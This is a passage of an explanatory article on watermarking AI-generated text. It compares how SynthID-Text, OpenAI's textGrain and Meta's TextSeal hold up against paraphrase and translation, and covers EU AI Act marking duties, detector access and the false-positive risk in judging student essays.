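| None | 1.000 | 0% | 0.998 | 0% |
| Synonyms for up to 70% of words | 0.884 | 3.5% | 0.965 | 3% |
| Light paraphrase with some reordering | 0.842 | 23% | 0.923 | 5% |
| Mixed with ten times as much human text | 0.788 | 53% | 0.891 | 22.5% |
| Translated into Chinese and back | 0.711 | 22.5% | 0.777 | 7% |

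These scores overstate how well detection worked. Half of the texts were watermarked, so a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.667, and 0.711 is barely above that. Han and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 after each change. In the mixed documents, that threshold caught 99.5% of the watermarked texts but wrongly flagged more than half of the human ones, which would make it useless for judging an essay. An operator has to fix the threshold in advance, and at 1% false positives the detection rate would be much lower. The effect of translation varied by language, with an F1 of 0.738 for French, 0.813 for Italian and 0.819 for Japanese.

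Mixing differs from the other changes because it leaves the watermarked passage intact, so a better search can find it. In *TextSeal*, Meta's researchers placed a 400-token watermarked passage in longer and longer Wikipedia texts. Tests that scored the whole document lost the signal once the document passed about 4,000 tokens. A detector that searched for the most suspicious stretches, and corrected for the number of stretches it had tried, still found strong evidence at 12,000 tokens. The researchers consider SynthID-Text's Bayesian score incompatible with this kind of search, so an operator may have to choose between the best score for unaltered watermarked text and the best search for a watermarked passage in a long document.

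SynGuard improved the F1 by between 9% and 13% in the four altered conditions. Some of that may be noise, because when Han and colleagues repeated the mixing test, plain SynthID-Text scored 0.821 instead of 0.788, which would cut SynGuard's gain there from 13% to about 9%. For text translated into Chinese and back, SynGuard detected only slightly more of the watermarked texts (68.0% against 67.5%), and its advantage came from fewer false positives. It also took about twice as long to run. Because it pushes the model towards tokens that a separate semantic model scores highly, it is probably distortionary, a serious drawback for a company that chose SynthID-Text to protect quality.

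Dathathri and colleagues accept that paraphrasing by a language model weakens the watermark, but add that it "usually does change the text significantly". This is a fair reply where the exact wording matters, as in a polished article or a poem, but a much weaker one for a student who needs only an acceptable essay or a propagandist who needs only the message. Han and colleagues also found that even light paraphrasing raised false positives. The watermark is therefore best suited to text that people copy without trying to disguise it.

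Forgery is a separate risk, and Jovanović and colleagues found SynthID-Text harder to spoof than earlier schemes, but not immune.

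## Text watermarks in products and law since 2024

Even a watermark that nobody could remove or forge would identify only text from companies that apply it, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged. In 2024, OpenAI had its own text watermark but chose not to release it. The company worried that bad actors could get around the watermark and that it could affect groups such as non-English speakers more than others, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI's text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text*. A company that marked its text may also have risked losing customers to competitors that didn't. European law has since reduced that risk by requiring all providers in the European market to mark AI-generated text.

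### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

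The Act does not prescribe a technique. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out the details and gives signatories a recognised way to show compliance. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, about 150 words of English. Images, PDFs and Word documents also need signed metadata, but plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. Providers may also log their output, but a log alone does not satisfy the Code.

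Signatories to the Code must test their marks against paraphrasing, repeated translation and deliberate removal. Each company uses its own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and the Code sets no minimum detection rate for any of these tests, so a fairly weak text watermark could comply.

In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) exempts source code, very short outputs, grammar correction and translation from marking. Summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning of a text. Organisations that publish AI-generated text have a separate duty to add a visible label. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, this duty covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if someone legally responsible for the publication has properly reviewed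 the text. The Commission counts students who use AI for homework as personal users, who have no labelling duty, so the hidden mark may be the only signal that an essay is AI-generated.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to a list kept by the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the section for providers. The list does not include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Act still applies to non-signatories that offer AI systems in the EU, but they must show compliance another way.

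Open models remain the largest gap. A company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model must mark the chatbot's text, even if it releases the whole system under an open-source licence. But the Commission does not treat a model on its own as an AI system, so it only encourages developers who publish models to build in marking. Anyone who runs such a model controls how the software picks each token (InfoQ, *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation*, 2026). SynthID-Text works in that software and does not change the model's weights, so a user can leave it out.

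California and China require less than Europe does. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect at the same time as the European rules, requires hidden marks in images, video and audio but does not cover text. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text but only encourage watermarks, while requiring visible labels in many cases and hidden labels in a file's metadata. Copying the words out of a file leaves its metadata behind, so China's rules don't ensure that plain text carries a mark either.

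### Claude

Anthropic announced on 11 August 2026 that new Claude models would put watermarks in text and signed metadata in files. In its notice, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic adds watermark to Claude generated content* (2026), the company promised technical guidance later. On 14 August, it said that the text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text and carries no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

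Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The watermark works at the model level, so it also applies when businesses use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By November, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 14 models, from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2, with text watermarks both in Anthropic's own products and through those cloud partners. Four older models had only partial support for marking. Sonnet 4.6 may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes its temperature or top-*k* setting.

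Anthropic says the watermark will be weak in short or factual passages and in code, though comments in the code can carry some of it. When Claude proofreads a person's text, only the few words Claude changes can carry the watermark.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could add an AI watermark to them. The risk depends heavily on the task. Suppose a press release has 500 tokens and, as in the earlier one-layer example, each free choice is between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If Claude makes only 20 such choices and copies everything else, the average score rises by about 0.2 standard deviations, far too little to detect. If it translates the whole release and every token is a free choice, the average score rises by about 5.4 standard deviations.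 A real translation would score well below that because the original text limits the wording, but it could still test positive.

Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. It therefore marks some text that the Commission's guidelines exempt.

### Google, OpenAI and the other signatories

Google had been watermarking text in the Gemini app since May 2024, but developers who paid to use Gemini in their own products struggled to find out whether their text was watermarked too. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small European game asked because the AI Act required an answer. The first person to reply said that the text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. In August, after checking with colleagues, that person corrected the answer and said that text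 from both the API and Google AI Studio is watermarked. Google does not publish when each model began to watermark its text.

OpenAI reversed its 2024 decision and now uses its own method, textGrain. For each token, textGrain prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, which average to the original ones. It uses the key to select one version, and the model draws a token from it at random. OpenAI says it wanted more control over the balance between detection and variety than SynthID or Meta's TextSeal offered. It reports that textGrain detects a share of watermarked texts similar to or higher than SynthID-Text's, and it plans to open-source the method.

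The detection rates OpenAI has published are modest. OpenAI translated 500 English prompts into the 23 other official EU languages and set the false-positive rate at 1%. The detector caught 69.0% of watermarked texts in Spanish, the best result, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in languages where the detection rate was below 60%, which improved detection in those languages.

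ChatGPT's text carries the watermark only in the EU, though developers anywhere can turn it on for text they generate through OpenAI's API. A teacher in Ohio is therefore more likely to receive a watermarked essay from a student who used Claude than from one who used ChatGPT.

The other signatories have given less detail. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Meta promised in July to adopt and develop marking tools, and that Microsoft is changing its internal governance and risk management to comply. OpenAI says that watermark coverage for its models on Microsoft's Azure service varies.

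### Does the watermark harm writing?

In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology blogger John Gruber (2026) argues that any loss of writing quality caused by a watermark is unacceptable. He wants a model to choose the most precise words every time, because no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. For example, he considers "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" different sentences, though they express a similar idea. He accepts that speed and cost limit how well a model can write, because he benefits from both, but he objects to a watermark because it serves someone else's purpose.

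Gruber describes Claude's watermark as a slight preference for words on a secret green list, like a crooked coin that lands on one side 51% of the time, and InfoQ describes it in much the same way. Both descriptions match the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which changes a model's average probabilities. Anthropic says its own method changes only the source of the randomness. It compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi can recognise afterwards how they were chosen.

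This is a good answer to the charge that the watermark makes Claude choose worse words. Even without a watermark, Claude does not pick the best word at every step. If it gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, it writes "grey" four times in ten, whether or not "grey" is the better word. A non-distortionary tournament keeps those proportions on average. Gruber's standard is an argument against any random choice of words. A developer could nearly eliminate the randomness by setting the temperature close to zero, which would also leave almost no room for a watermark. However, the most likely word is not always the most precise one.

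The Monopoly comparison leaves out that the watermark's seed depends on the preceding words, whereas the next digit of pi doesn't depend on where a player's piece is standing. If Anthropic keeps one key for a long time, the same few preceding words will tilt the choice the same way for every Claude user.

Anthropic also says that it doesn't apply the watermark where only one answer is right. In the published method, the tournament runs at those steps too, but has only a small effect. If a wrong token has a 1% chance of being picked, one layer raises that to about 2% with some seeds and lowers it to 0.01% with others. The average across seeds is still 1%, so the watermark adds no errors overall, but it can influence where they occur. Claude's version may handle such cases differently. Anthropic found no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests, but gives no figures for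 them.

Whether customers should be able to refuse the watermark is still an open question. OpenAI lets developers decide, while Anthropic applies its mark everywhere and describes no way to turn it off. Gruber's complaint that the tool is serving someone other than the customer would still apply even if no reader could notice a difference in the text.

### Who can check a text

Each provider's key detects only that provider's watermark. To check an essay of unknown origin, a teacher would have to query Anthropic, Google and OpenAI separately, and three negative results would not rule out another model. Using more detectors also increases the chance of a false positive. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of texts and their errors are independent, three detectors together wrongly flag about 3%, and ten wrongly flag almost 10%.

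Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026. The site checks images, video and audio, but not text (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). It also recognises marks in media from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, which shows that companies can share a detector. The checks built into Gemini, Search and Chrome are also for images, video and audio, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. A Google representative confirmed on the developer forum that the public has no tool for checking Gemini's text.

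In August, Anthropic promised to offer a detection API, a service that other software can query, soon. By November it was running one as a private preview. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. A school may get access, but a student contesting an accusation probably cannot. OpenAI's text detector is open only to approved research, academic and similar institutions. The detector's first partners include John Thickstun, who had called for the top five providers to watermark their output, and Martin Vechev, one of the ETH Zurich researchers who tested SynthID-Text.

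The Code allows these restrictions because text detectors can give misleading or uncertain results. The restrictions also improve security, since an attacker with unlimited access could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. But the Code requires signatories to give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including journalists, fact-checkers and regulators. OpenAI's published criteria look narrower, and the Google representative mentioned no such access for text.

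Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common way of sending a text to each relevant detector, build a shared detector, or add a publicly readable signpost that shows which detector to use. The signpost seems hardest to adapt to plain text, because it would probably have to be a second watermark that draws on the same limited entropy as the first.

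### What a positive result means

A detector's flags are more reliable when watermarked text is more common. Suppose a detector flags 95% of watermarked texts and 1% of other texts. If 1,000 of 10,000 essays are watermarked, it flags 950 of them and 90 of the other 9,000, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If only 100 are watermarked, it flags 95 of them and 99 of the other 9,900, so about 49% of its flags are correct.

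The table shows the same calculation with OpenAI's detection rate for Romanian before the company strengthened the watermark, and with a hypothetical detector that catches fewer texts than the first but has a much stricter threshold.

| Watermarked texts caught | Other texts wrongly flagged | Flags that are right, if 1 text in 10 is watermarked | Flags that are right, if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|
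| 95% | 1% | 91% | 49% |
| 42.2% | 1% | 82% | 30% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 99% | 86% |

For anyone deciding whether to accuse a student, a low false-positive rate matters more than a high detection rate. The relevant base rate is the share of essays watermarked by the provider whose detector the school uses, which may be small even where many students use AI.

A correct flag shows that the model was involved at some point, but not who wrote the text or whether anyone broke a rule. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, recommends that people review high-stakes automated decisions.

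A student might write an essay in Polish and ask Claude to translate it into English. Because Claude chooses every English word, the detector may flag the essay just as it would if Claude had also supplied the argument. Yet the student's school may allow translation, and the Commission does not require a mark on it. People writing in a second language have more reason to use such help, so detectors may flag their work more often, a risk OpenAI raised in 2024.
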